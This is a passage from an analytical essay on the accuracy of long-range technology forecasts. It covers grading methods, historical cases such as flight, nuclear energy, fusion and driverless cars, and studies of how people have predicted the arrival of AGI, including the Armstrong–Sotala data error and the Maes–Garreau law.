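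The two men also had different standards for a good record. Karnofsky was testing the claim that long-range predictions are worthless, and 45% is encouraging by that standard. Luu wanted to know whether readers should trust futurists and their reasoning. He objected that many of them extended a favourite trend into fields they knew little about, and he did not think an occasional correct prediction made up for that. Even by Arb's figures, a reader who believed everything Clarke predicted would have been wrong more often than right, which supports Luu's distrust of futurists.

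### When a forecast comes true ten years late

Suppose an engineer predicts in 1960 that a device will be on sale by 2000, and it goes on sale in 2010. A grader who applies the deadline strictly will mark the forecast wrong. The 30% rule counts it as right, because 30% of 40 years is 12 years, which extends the deadline to 2012. Kott and Perconti's graders would also accept it if a complete version of the device had passed its tests by 2000. Funk would accept it only if the device had a market of more than $10 billion when he checked. If the engineer had made the same prediction in 1990, the 30% rule would extend the deadline by only three years, and the forecast would fail.

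The 30% rule can also turn a good forecast into a failure. Muehlhauser's 2019 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives examples from the Mullins study, which he had commissioned. In 1978 forecasters expected 55.2% of Canadian women of working age to be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the rule depends on when the figure first reached the predicted level. That happened in 1985, which was slightly too early, so the forecast failed.

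Another forecast, from 1975, correctly described the large antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. It also failed under the rule, with an error of 13 years, because the stations already had the antennas in 1972. The rule makes even less sense for a forecast that something will not happen, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

### Method, field and distance

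The most consistent result is that computing and information technology are easier to forecast than other fields. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found this using different forecasts and rules, and Kurzweil's record shows a similar pattern. Albright suggests that by 1967 computers and communications had already been growing steadily more capable and cheaper, and forecasters could extend those trends.

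Being a computing technology does not make AGI as predictable as the spread of office computers. In 1967, Kahn and Wiener could see that computer prices were falling and businesses were already buying the machines, but nobody had a comparable measure of progress toward human-level intelligence. In Funk's results, the magazine's biggest successes and biggest omissions all depended on better electronics or faster internet connections, so forecasters may do relatively well with the computing technologies they name and still overlook the most important ones.

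Trend-based forecasts usually beat expert opinion, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. In Mullins's study, 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts. All but one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer, so the low score could be due to the questions they asked or the difficulty of forecasting from 1964. Kott and Perconti's sources also relied heavily on expert judgment, and they scored 76% under a more lenient rule. Trends also exist only for things people already measure, so they cannot be used for every question experts have to answer.

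Findings conflict on whether accuracy falls as forecasts extend further into the future. Fye and colleagues found a sharp drop in accuracy after ten years, Mullins found none, and Kott and Perconti found high accuracy at twenty years or more. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, has reported typical errors of one to three years on forecasts ten years ahead, but the project did its own checking. No study has asked the same people the same kind of question over several long time horizons and graded all the answers by one rule.

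Fye and colleagues and Mullins agree that forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. This would surprise anyone who knows the early predictions about AI, but the calculation leaves out most of the forecasts that were much too early. Mullins could measure an error in years only if the event had happened, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis. Among the expert forecasts, 19 were of events that had happened, on average six years earlier than predicted, which makes the experts look too cautious. The other 39 had no date of occurrence, so they did not affect the average. Some of these may have predicted a level or a state of affairs that can't be dated, but if a predicted event was overdue and still had not happened, the forecast was too early.

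### Muehlhauser's reasons for caution

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from these studies how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts when making grants. He concluded in 2019 that he could learn very little from them, partly because many of the original forecasts were vague. Gordon and Helmer's report predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether this would include a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. The forecast came true with Deep Blue in 1997 if chess is enough, but it failed if "high-IQ" means broad intelligence.

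Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, but neither had figures for exactly that year, and the count also depends on how city boundaries are drawn.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words such as "likely" help little because people use them for very different probabilities. Muehlhauser's estimate for Kahn and Wiener shows how much a grader may have to infer from a few remarks.

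Muehlhauser considers it just as serious that nobody knows how difficult the forecasts were, which is also a problem with the gradings of Kurzweil. To measure skill, a researcher would need a comparison from the time of the forecast, such as a poll of educated people on the same questions or a simple extension of past trends. Most studies have neither, and Muehlhauser does not find the random guesses in Fye and colleagues' and Mullins's studies a convincing substitute. The same problem affects comparisons within a single study, since computing may have scored highest with Albright's judges because Kahn and Wiener made safer predictions about it.

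Most forecasters had little reason to try hard for accuracy, since nobody had planned to check their answers. No study randomly assigned people to different methods, so differences in accuracy between methods may have other causes. Muehlhauser's objections mean that a figure such as 35% or 76% describes one set of statements judged under one rule and can't be used as the probability that the next forecast will come true, but they don't show that long-range forecasting fails.

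The research Muehlhauser trusts most is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for probabilities on precise political and economic questions, such as whether a governing party would keep its majority. Tetlock has said that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. For questions one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from how often the events happened by about 15 percentage points, and their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes. For questions mostly three to five years ahead, the figures were about 16 points and 13%.

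Those results come from a book published in 2005, when only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The last of the 25-year forecasts, on questions such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, come due in 2026.

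## What do flight, nuclear energy and driverless cars show about predicting breakthroughs?

People who argue about AGI usually cite famous cases, such as the physicist who called atomic power "moonshine" or the companies that promised robotaxis by 2020, rather than success rates from large sets of forecasts. Writers often shorten these stories, which can obscure what the speaker was predicting. A forecast may be about whether something is possible, when it will first work, or when it will be cheap and common.

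### Flight

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb, usually cited as an expert who declared flight impossible, made a narrower claim. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), he wrote that the answer depended first on whether people made "the requisite scientific discoveries". He expected the first successful machine to "carry nothing heavier than an insect", in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009). Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* repeats his best-known claim, that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air, but retellings tend to drop the word "known".

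Newcomb returned to the subject on 22 October 1903. According to Today in Science History, he thought the twentieth century would "quite likely" bring flight between continents at speeds far beyond a bird's. He was right about the flights, but he believed they would require undiscovered natural forces. Eight weeks later, on 17 December, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a small petrol engine.

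Newcomb missed the answers to his physical arguments. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes his question about how a pilot could ever stop, since an aeroplane that loses speed also loses its support. A pilot does it by descending first and slowing down just above the ground, as the Wrights had already done in hundreds of glides. The newspaper digest *The Prospects for Flying* summarises another of his arguments, that weight grows with the cube of a machine's size. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the wing area only by four, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine that flies 41% faster can carry double the load on the same wing.

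Wilbur Wright told the engineer Octave Chanute in May 1900 that he believed flight was possible, but he was too pessimistic about the date. In a November 1908 speech, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he admitted telling Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". In the summer of 1901, their glider had produced much less lift than they expected from published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and made better tables, and two years later they flew. The only evidence for the "fifty years" is Wilbur's memory of a private remark, and Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville approved, gives the figure as a thousand years.

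On 9 October 1903, two days after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution fell into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* published an editorial mocking him. IFLScience's *The New York Times said machines wouldn't fly for a million years* describes the editorial's reasoning that birds needed a very long time to evolve wings, so engineers with worse materials might need "from one million to ten million years". EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* points out that the real wait was 69 days. The number was sarcastic, so it is unfair to grade it as a considered estimate. But the comparison with evolution was still bad, because engineers can test a wing much faster than evolution can.

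Another much-quoted line is "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", which Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* attributes to the physicist Lord Kelvin and dates to 1895. The line has no known source in his writings, but he did write in an 1896 letter that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning.

Aeroplanes became practical two years after they first flew. The longest flight of 1903 lasted 59 seconds. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* gives 1905 as the date of the first practical aeroplane, which could turn and stay up for half an hour. The Wright brothers did not fly in public until 1908. Many people had ignored earlier reports of their flights, and *They Wouldn't Believe* attributes this partly to scientists like Newcomb, whose arguments made the reports seem absurd.

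Around that time another astronomer, William Pickering, wrote that even if an aeroplane could cross the Atlantic with one or two passengers, only people rich enough to own a yacht could afford it. He was right for several decades. Scheduled passenger flights across the Atlantic began in 1939 at prices few people could pay, and it was not until the late 1950s that more passengers crossed by air than by sea.

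### The nuclear chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a new accelerator to fire protons at nuclei. Rutherford said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way", and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the report of his speech in *The Times*.

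He was right about that method. When a proton splits a lithium nucleus, it releases about 17 million electronvolts, the unit physicists use for energies this small. The proton may have needed only half a million to do this, so a single hit releases far more energy than it takes. But protons and nuclei repel each other because both carry a positive charge, and most protons lose their energy in collisions with electrons. Only about one in a hundred million hit its target. The accelerator therefore used 50 trillion electronvolts for every 17 million released, about three million times as much energy as it produced.

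Reports soon dropped the qualification. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short cable item printed two days later in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times*, said experiments had proved that the hope of releasing atomic energy was moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal *Nature*, also reported a general warning against looking for power in atoms, and it called the neutron, a particle discovered the year before, "a very powerful weapon of research".

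Neutrons avoid Rutherford's problem because they have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. In *England 1933*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard recalls that he was walking through London that autumn, thinking about Rutherford's remark, when he suddenly saw how a chain reaction might work. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech. If a nucleus that absorbs one neutron gives off two, those two can split two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings there are 2⁸⁰ splits, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium.

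Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He tried beryllium, but it didn't work, a colleague recalled in an interview for Web of Stories. Chemists in Berlin supplied the missing fact in December 1938, when they found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard recalled that in early 1939 Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, still called a chain reaction a "remote possibility." When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

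Fermi led the team that started the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. His 10% estimate would have a Brier score of 0.81, but this is only one forecast, and it may have been reasonable given what he knew. He also took the 10% chance seriously enough to do the experiments that proved his estimate too low.

Rutherford may not have believed what he said about atomic energy. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford understood what neutrons might do and deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes his fear that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. This doesn't prove that he misled his audience in 1933, since the reason he gave them was true.

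### Nuclear power and fusion

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers on 16 September 1954 that it was "not too much to expect" that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He was looking a generation ahead and did not name the technology, though people often quote the line as the nuclear industry's promise of free electricity. His son later said he meant fusion, while many historians think he meant ordinary reactors. "Too cheap to meter" also doesn't mean free, because a company can charge a flat monthly fee, as many do for internet access.

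Whichever he meant, it did not happen. Nuclear power was clearly possible by 1954, and a small Soviet reactor had begun supplying a grid that June, so his mistake was entirely about cost. Guy Suits, the head of research at General Electric, had already called atomic power "exceptionally costly and inconvenient" in 1951. Although uranium is cheap, the plants are expensive to build. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion, and the second opened in 2024, seven years late.

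Fusion joins light nuclei, as the Sun does, instead of splitting heavy ones. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva by predicting that within two decades someone would find a way of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". He added that this would solve the world's energy problems forever, so he clearly meant a source of power. That prediction failed, since no fusion plant supplied the public with electricity by 1975 and none does today. It came true only in the narrower sense that an experiment at Los Alamos produced controlled fusion in 1958. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after putting in 2.05, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

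The American fusion plan of 1976 was a more careful forecast. The Energy Research and Development Administration, then in charge of fusion research, set out five levels of spending and the result it expected from each. The most expensive would produce a demonstration power plant in 1990, and the next three in 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest level, roughly the budget at the time, the agency expected no such plant. In 1980 Congress passed a law aiming for a plant by 2000, but never provided the money. From the 1980s, spending was below the lowest level in the plan.

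The agency made its dates depend on funding, so nobody can count them as failed forecasts. The plan also doesn't prove that the money would have been enough. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, has received many billions of dollars, yet its managers have moved the start of research from the 2010s to 2034.

### Driverless cars

Some experts had doubted that computers could drive at all. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with a person ready to take over.

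The companies then made the opposite mistake. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run a robotaxi service in big cities in 2019, but it gave up on robotaxis in 2024. Elon Musk said in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides came in 2025, with an employee in the car. Confidence about AI was also high outside the car industry. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

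Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, came closest. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had predicted. But in 2018 Waymo and Jaguar had announced up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Several years after the target date, the service was therefore providing about 71,000 rides a day, or 7% of the million.

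The same report gives about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024, so Waymo's service has grown tenfold in two and a half years. It now runs in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), though some outlets group them into 13 areas. Ordinary ride-hailing is still far larger, with Uber's customers worldwide taking about 3.5 billion trips, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025, a rate more than 500 times Waymo's present one.

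Waymo isn't cheap to run either. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown.

Driverless cars also keep encountering situations they can't handle. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that the cars can identify everything on the road but often miss the context,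 and that they remain safer than human drivers (WFTV, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*).

### Where the errors fall

The table sorts the main forecasts by the question each one answered.

| Case | Is it possible? | When will it first work? | When will it be cheap and common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Newcomb: only after new discoveries. Too pessimistic | Wilbur Wright: about 1951. 48 years too late | Pickering: only for the rich. Right for decades, then too pessimistic |
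| Chain reaction | Rutherford: not with protons. Right, but too narrow. Fermi: 10%. It happened | No date given | Not applicable |
| Nuclear power | Settled by 1954 | Already working in 1954 | Strauss: within a generation. Too optimistic |
| Fusion | Bhabha: yes. Right | Bhabha: by 1975. Too early. 1976 plan: 1990–2005 if funded. Can't be scored | Not reached |
| Driverless cars | Levy and Murnane: doubtful. Too pessimistic | Brin: by 2017. About three years too early | Waymo and Jaguar: a million trips a day by the early 2020s. Too optimistic |

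In these cases, the doubters' mistakes were mostly about whether the technology was possible, and the enthusiasts' were mostly about when it would become cheap and common. Some forecasts of the first working version were too optimistic, and others were too pessimistic.

A plausible reason for this is that a technology is possible if just one method works, but becomes common only if many things go right. A sceptic who rules out the methods he knows can miss one he doesn't. Suppose that robotaxis can become common only with reliable software, affordable cars, permission from regulators, insurance and willing passengers, and that each has an 80% chance of being ready by a certain year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five will be ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but a company that thinks only about its software will estimate 80%.

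### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Arthur C. Clarke, whose own forecasts were right about as often as they were wrong, divided sceptics' mistakes into two kinds in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, he doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke gave Newcomb as an example of the first and Rutherford as an example of the second.

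Rutherford fits fairly well. The neutron was known in 1933 and had been praised in *Nature* beside his warning, but nobody could have deduced from it that uranium splits. Newcomb is a harder case. Gliders had carried people and petrol engines were getting lighter, so he could have drawn a better conclusion. Yet Wilbur Wright knew far more about gliders and was just as pessimistic in 1901. This came less from a lack of nerve than from misleading published figures for lift, which he needed a wind tunnel to correct.

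Clarke's categories, failures of nerve and failures of imagination, also don't cover Strauss, Bhabha or Musk, who had plenty of nerve and imagination. And he chose sceptics who had been proved wrong. The United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aeroplane before cancelling it in 1961, and hardly anyone remembers the engineers who said it was a bad idea. A reader who knows only Clarke's examples will think that doubt about new technology is nearly always a mistake.

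### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, is credited with saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Because the saying is about effects, it applies best to forecasts that a technology will become cheap and common. It does not fit the years before the first flight, when most people expected too little in the short run. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* quotes Orville Wright's recollection that people generally thought flight impossible.

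The first half of the law describes robotaxis and nuclear power well, but these cases give much less support to the second half. Pickering underestimated air travel in the long run, but Strauss's forecast for nuclear power still looks too optimistic after 72 years. It is too early to judge whether the second half holds for fusion and driverless cars.

Amara's law is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts. If a technology disappoints for thirty years, a believer in the law can say the long run hasn't begun. A forecaster could test the law only by naming dates beforehand, for instance by predicting that robotaxis will fall short of today's expectations in 2030 and exceed them in 2045.

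### Why the cases give no base rate for AGI

Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate of the base rate, meaning the share of technologies that arrived sooner than experts expected. Two of these five, flight and the chain reaction, arguably did. Even if the five had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 85%.

Nobody chose flight, nuclear energy and driverless cars as examples at random. If experts dismiss 1,000 inventions and are right about 950, a writer who collects the ten most embarrassing quotations will draw all of them from the other 50, and the resulting book will make it seem that experts are always wrong. The studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues avoid this problem by grading whole sets of forecasts, but those sets contain nothing much like AGI.

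It is also unclear which case AGI resembles, and the forecast depends largely on which one is chosen. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, it is like the chain reaction before 1938, and it could come suddenly or not for a very long time. If it needs mainly money and engineering, fusion may be a better comparison. Driverless cars are the only case that is itself AI, and they suggest a long struggle with rare situations. But a robotaxi company has to buy cars and win approval city by city, while a new language model can reach millions of users in a day.

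### What an analogy can still establish

A single case can refute a general rule. Szilard thought of the chain reaction about a day after Rutherford's speech, so AGI need not be far off just because leading researchers see no way to build it. A working system also does not guarantee widespread use within a few years. Six years after Waymo opened its driverless service, its fleet carries 7% of the trips once announced.

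Analogies can also show which fact would change a forecast. Forecasts about the chain reaction depended on how many neutrons a splitting nucleus gives off, and once physicists had measured that in 1939, doubts like Fermi's became much harder to hold. Forecasts about fusion depended partly on the budget. If a forecaster names the equivalent fact for AGI, such as whether AI systems can do research without human help, other people can check it.

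Birds proved that heavy bodies can fly, and the human brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible, but neither shows when people could build a machine that does the same. The *New York Times* tried to predict when people would fly from how long flight had taken to evolve. The argument that AGI must be distant because the brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve has the same flaw. Rejecting that argument removes one reason to expect a long wait, but it does not provide a reason to expect a short one.

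## Is AGI always twenty years away?

People joke that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be, and they make the same joke about AGI, usually with twenty years. If the joke is right, a forecast of "twenty years" mostly reflects forecasters' habits and is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. The Maes–Garreau law is the claim that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Researchers tested both claims in the 2010s, mostly on a single collection of predictions.

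In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested why forecasters tend to place AGI about twenty years away. *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) reprints the passage. A date two decades away is close enough to interest people but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Forecasting a date less than fifteen years away is harder, because a technology that close probably already exists as a laboratory prototype. Twenty years may also be about as long as the forecaster has left in his career, which limits the damage to his reputation if he is wrong.

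### The 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for this habit in a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the predictions from the literature for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. Many gave no date, and some were philosophical arguments that computers could never think. Armstrong and Sotala could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of them.

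Very few of the 95 predictions were as specific as "a 50% chance by 2040", so Armstrong converted each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a survey. If someone had predicted only superintelligence, or only some partial form of AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. These rules can separate people who probably agree. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who says "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". The midpoint rule could put their forecasts fifty years apart.

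The most common distance was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 34 of the 95 predictions (36%). But nearly two-thirds fell outside that range, and predictions made at about the same time often differed by fifty years. Some range will be the most common in any set of predictions, so the cluster alone doesn't show that forecasters chose twenty years for their own convenience.

Fifteen of the predictions had failed, and a graph of how far ahead they had placed AGI looked much like the graphs for the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AGI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2011, all three ten-year predictions have failed, along with two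 of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions average about 17 years and the full set averages 20, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. If failed predictions look like the full set, the mix has probably changed over time.

### The misread spreadsheet

The paper's best-known finding was that experts and laypeople make similar predictions. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The graphs of the two groups were almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise improved a forecast.

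Armstrong and Sotala had compared the wrong groups. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet Armstrong had released in *AI timeline prediction data* had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had eight columns for how the person had arrived at the prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label was on 62 predictions and absent from 33, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala thought they must have used this label to separate the two groups, and both men accepted that the finding came from an error.

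A prediction seems to have counted as "expert authority" if it rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, whether the predictor was that expert or a layperson relying on one. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated an expert's hunch counted as an expert. The experts included Brad Darrach, who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky, but not Ben Goertzel or Marcus Hutter, who both worked on AGI. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good were in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another.

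Repeated names made up only just over a tenth of the data, so they don't fully explain why the groups looked alike. Armstrong and Sotala found at most that people who give reasons for a date choose much the same dates as people who don't. Grace doubted that even this meant much, because the groups were so mixed.

AI Impacts had meanwhile edited the database. It removed survey results, duplicates and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing ones, leaving 65 predictions. It also sorted the predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Armstrong then redid the comparison with these four groups.

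| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, in which case the 13% for "others" is a single person. Even so, AGI researchers chose 10 to 25 years twice as often as other AI researchers did. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career, so this difference doesn't prove that AGI researchers know something the others don't.

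Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". But that range is about one and a half times as wide as the original 16 to 25 years and contains the same share of predictions, 36%, so the predictions are less tightly clustered than they first appeared.

The correction does not make the experts good forecasters either. Armstrong and Sotala had a separate argument against relying on them, based on research on expert judgment and not on the spreadsheet. Experts do well at repetitive tasks when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts the date of AGI may wait a whole career to find out.

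### Do forecasters expect AGI before they die?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and expected to do so soon. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", which her colleague Rodney Brooks later described in a book. Maes had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such "uploading", and compared the date each person gave with the year they would turn seventy. The years matched in every case. Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

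Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope among people who expected a singularity. As Kelly stated it, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. This is weaker than what Maes reported, since a date forty years before the predictor's death would also fit. Kelly's evidence was weaker still, because only about half of the singularity predictions he collected fell within the predictor's lifetime, even when he assumed that everyone lives to 100. He also suggested an explanation that doesn't involve the fear of death, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone.

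Sotala tested the law on MIRI's database and posted the results under Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012). He could use 65 predictions where he knew the forecaster's age or where the date was so late that the forecaster would obviously be dead. Assuming that everyone lives to 80, he found that 31 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 fell after it. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, the figures were 19 and 27.

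He then calculated how far each of 37 predicted dates was from the predictor's expected death. The dates ranged from 41 years before it to 184 years after it, and only six were within five years of it. The median, two years after expected death, therefore looks like stronger support for Maes than it is. In the published paper, which used 55 predictions, 12 (22%) were within five years of expected death.

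The median forecast in the database puts AGI thirty years away, which may match forecasters' remaining life expectancy only by coincidence. A fifty-year-old who expects to live to 80 and says "thirty years" has named the year he expects to die, whether or not he was thinking about it.

Comparing older and younger forecasters avoids this problem. If people put AGI at the end of their lives, a thirty-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a seventy-year-old in ten, and the correlation between age and forecast distance would be close to −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in distance.

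Forecasters' ages can have no effect on their predictions even when most of them expect to live to see AGI. Suppose five people aged 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 all predict AGI in thirty years, and all expect to live to 80. The three youngest expect to see it and the two oldest do not. If everyone in the group were under fifty, they would all expect to see it. The share of forecasters who expect to see AGI therefore mostly reflects how young they are.

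The lack of any effect of age also does not support Bostrom's suggestion about careers, since a forecaster near retirement could safely name an earlier date than a young one. But it does not refute Maes. As AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out, she was studying predictions of uploading, which might save a person from death directly. Human-level AI would not do that by itself, so wishful thinking about death could affect predictions of uploading without affecting predictions of AI.

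### Who publishes a date?

The people in MIRI's database mostly chose to make their predictions in public, and those who expect AGI soon have more reason to do so. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several ways in which this could distort the record. A researcher who thinks AGI is ten years away will want to warn people or help them prepare, and publishers will be interested. One who thinks it is a century away may never mention it. (Very late dates can also be surprising enough to publish, so the bias doesn't always run in one direction.)

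The way people collect predictions can make this worse. An early version of the database counted Kurzweil's side of his Turing test bet with Mitch Kapor as a prediction, but left out Kapor's side. AI Impacts also imagines ten authors who write books about the year 2050 and expect AGI in ten different decades of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others leave it out. A collector who read all ten books would find five predictions with a median around 2025, although the median for all ten authors would be around 2050.

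People who think AGI is impossible are also missing from the graphs, because they give no date. Armstrong found no prediction from before the 1990s that put AGI more than fifty years away. He attributes this to early sceptics saying "never". Later sceptics were more willing to say "in a century or two".

The database also draws on a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser traced 46 of its 65 predictions to three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who mostly knew one another through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a study of machine-learning researchers, cites a much larger count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including those from surveys.

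Surveys should suffer less from this bias, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and answering takes little effort. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. In three cases the survey's median fell within the range of the statements. Of the other four medians, three were later, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and one was 2 years earlier, for an average of about ten years later. The comparison is rough, and Kruel's interviews are included in both the surveys and the statements. AI Impacts concludes that this selection bias probably makes public statements less than a decade too early. An error of that size matters more for a forecast of "twenty years" than for a forecast of AGI in 2100.

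### Does the distance shrink?

The table shows three ways forecasts could change over three decades, all starting from a 1990 forecast that AGI is forty years away.

| Year of forecast | Constant distance | Fixed date | Slowly shrinking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2030 (40 years) | 2030 (40 years) | 2030 (40 years) |
| 2000 | 2040 (40 years) | 2030 (30 years) | 2035 (35 years) |
| 2010 | 2050 (40 years) | 2030 (20 years) | 2040 (30 years) |
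| 2020 | 2060 (40 years) | 2030 (10 years) | 2045 (25 years) |

In the last column, forecasters postpone the date of AGI by five years every decade. Critics can fairly say that the date keeps slipping, but the predicted wait still shrinks by five years over that time.

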